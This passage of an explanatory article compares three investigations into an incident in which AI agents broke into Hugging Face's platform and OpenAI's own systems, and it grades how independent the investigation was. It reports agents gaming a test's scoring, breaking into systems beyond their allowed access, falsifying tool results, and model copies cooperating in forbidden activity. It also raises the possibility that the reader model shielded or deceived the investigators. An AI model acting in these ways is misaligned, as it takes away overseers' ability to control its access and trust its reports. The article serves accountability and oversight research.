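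This matters most for findings that something did not happen. If an AI reader reports that an agent falsified a result, a person can check the transcript, but confirming that no agent tried to warn a human would require reading everything. The search for such warnings returned ten possible cases. Three to six were real examples of agents considering a warning, and none of those agents sent one. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people also depends on such searches. Both findings may well be correct, but an AI reader that tends to excuse agents could easily have missed exceptions.

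The team also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deceived it. Other copies of the model had cooperated with agents in activity that the copies knew was forbidden, and reading about this might have encouraged the AI readers to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. They could have tested the readers on planted deceptions or given a sample to a different company's model, but METR's account of its methods includes neither test.

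### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face's reconstruction is a partial check on the other two because it started from the victim's records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the 17,600 actions down by day. The busiest was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total. The METR team found that messages on the board peaked on the same day. Although the two counts measure different things, their shared peak makes it unlikely that either source is badly wrong about when the attack grew.

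They agree less on why the agents did it.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its platform's logs; agents' logs from an outside machine | Its own systems' logs; transcripts with reasoning | Message board; about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning |
| Period | 9–13 July | April to July | Mainly 7–13 July |
| Agents' aim | Steal the test's solutions | Find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

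Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aim from their actions, and a search for solutions would look much like a search for clues about scoring. METR's account is more convincing on this point because its team could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. Many of the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were worried about the grader. But OpenAI had the same kind of evidence, so access to the agents' reasoning does not explain why its account differs from METR's.

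The accounts are also not fully independent, because METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the intrusion, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. OpenAI's report is the only one of the three that covers both the warning signs from the spring and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

### How independent the investigation was

I assigned the grades below using the scales of Ghanem and Al-Bander, who have not graded this investigation themselves. Their overall grade for an audit is the lowest of its three grades.

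| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control and payment | 2 | Separate organisations and no fee, but OpenAI invited them and they had no right to enter |
| Shared components, AI reading only | 0 | GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's systems |
| Shared components, after a person rechecked the transcript | 2 | A person does not share the model's blind spots, but the data still came through OpenAI |
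| Evidence | 1 | OpenAI held the transcripts, and no outsider held a checkpoint |

A finding that relies only on the AI readers therefore gets 0 overall. For transcripts of the unreleased model, the components grade could be 1, because a different model from the same company did the reading. If a person has confirmed the finding in the original transcript, the overall grade rises to 1, and the evidence becomes the limiting factor. The higher grade applies only to what the person read, not to passages the AI never selected.

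The 2 for control is generous, because the scale doesn't measure who chooses the questions or edits the report, the powers OpenAI's critics objected to most. The evidence grade may be too low for Hugging Face's logs. They had no outside checkpoint either, but OpenAI could not have altered them, so they are strong evidence of what reached Hugging Face's servers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's restrictions

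Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have trade secrets.

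Some commenters on LessWrong went further. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people again. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. Another objected that using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader would fail completely if the models were conspiring.

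An OpenAI spokesperson replied in the article carried by The Indian Express that the company had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The investigators also defended the arrangement. METR calls it "an excellent precedent" and credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and bringing the team back twice to fill gaps.

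The history of the three visits supports both sides. OpenAI widened the team's access when the evidence proved inadequate, and its staff helped measure the gap. But the investigation was originally planned to last two days. If it had ended then, it would have rested on about 30% of the agents' activity, and the report would not have mentioned the falsified tool results. Cotra told the New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The next investigators would need another company to be equally willing to extend their stay.

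METR had already proposed a more regular process in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The investigators would ask what drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it. Companies would still report their own incidents under the proposal, which they now do voluntarily. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants to make reporting mandatory.

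The August investigation covered only part of what METR had proposed, because OpenAI's terms excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI examined that question itself and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model. It also found that training had in some cases rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. The METR team had no mandate to check those findings.
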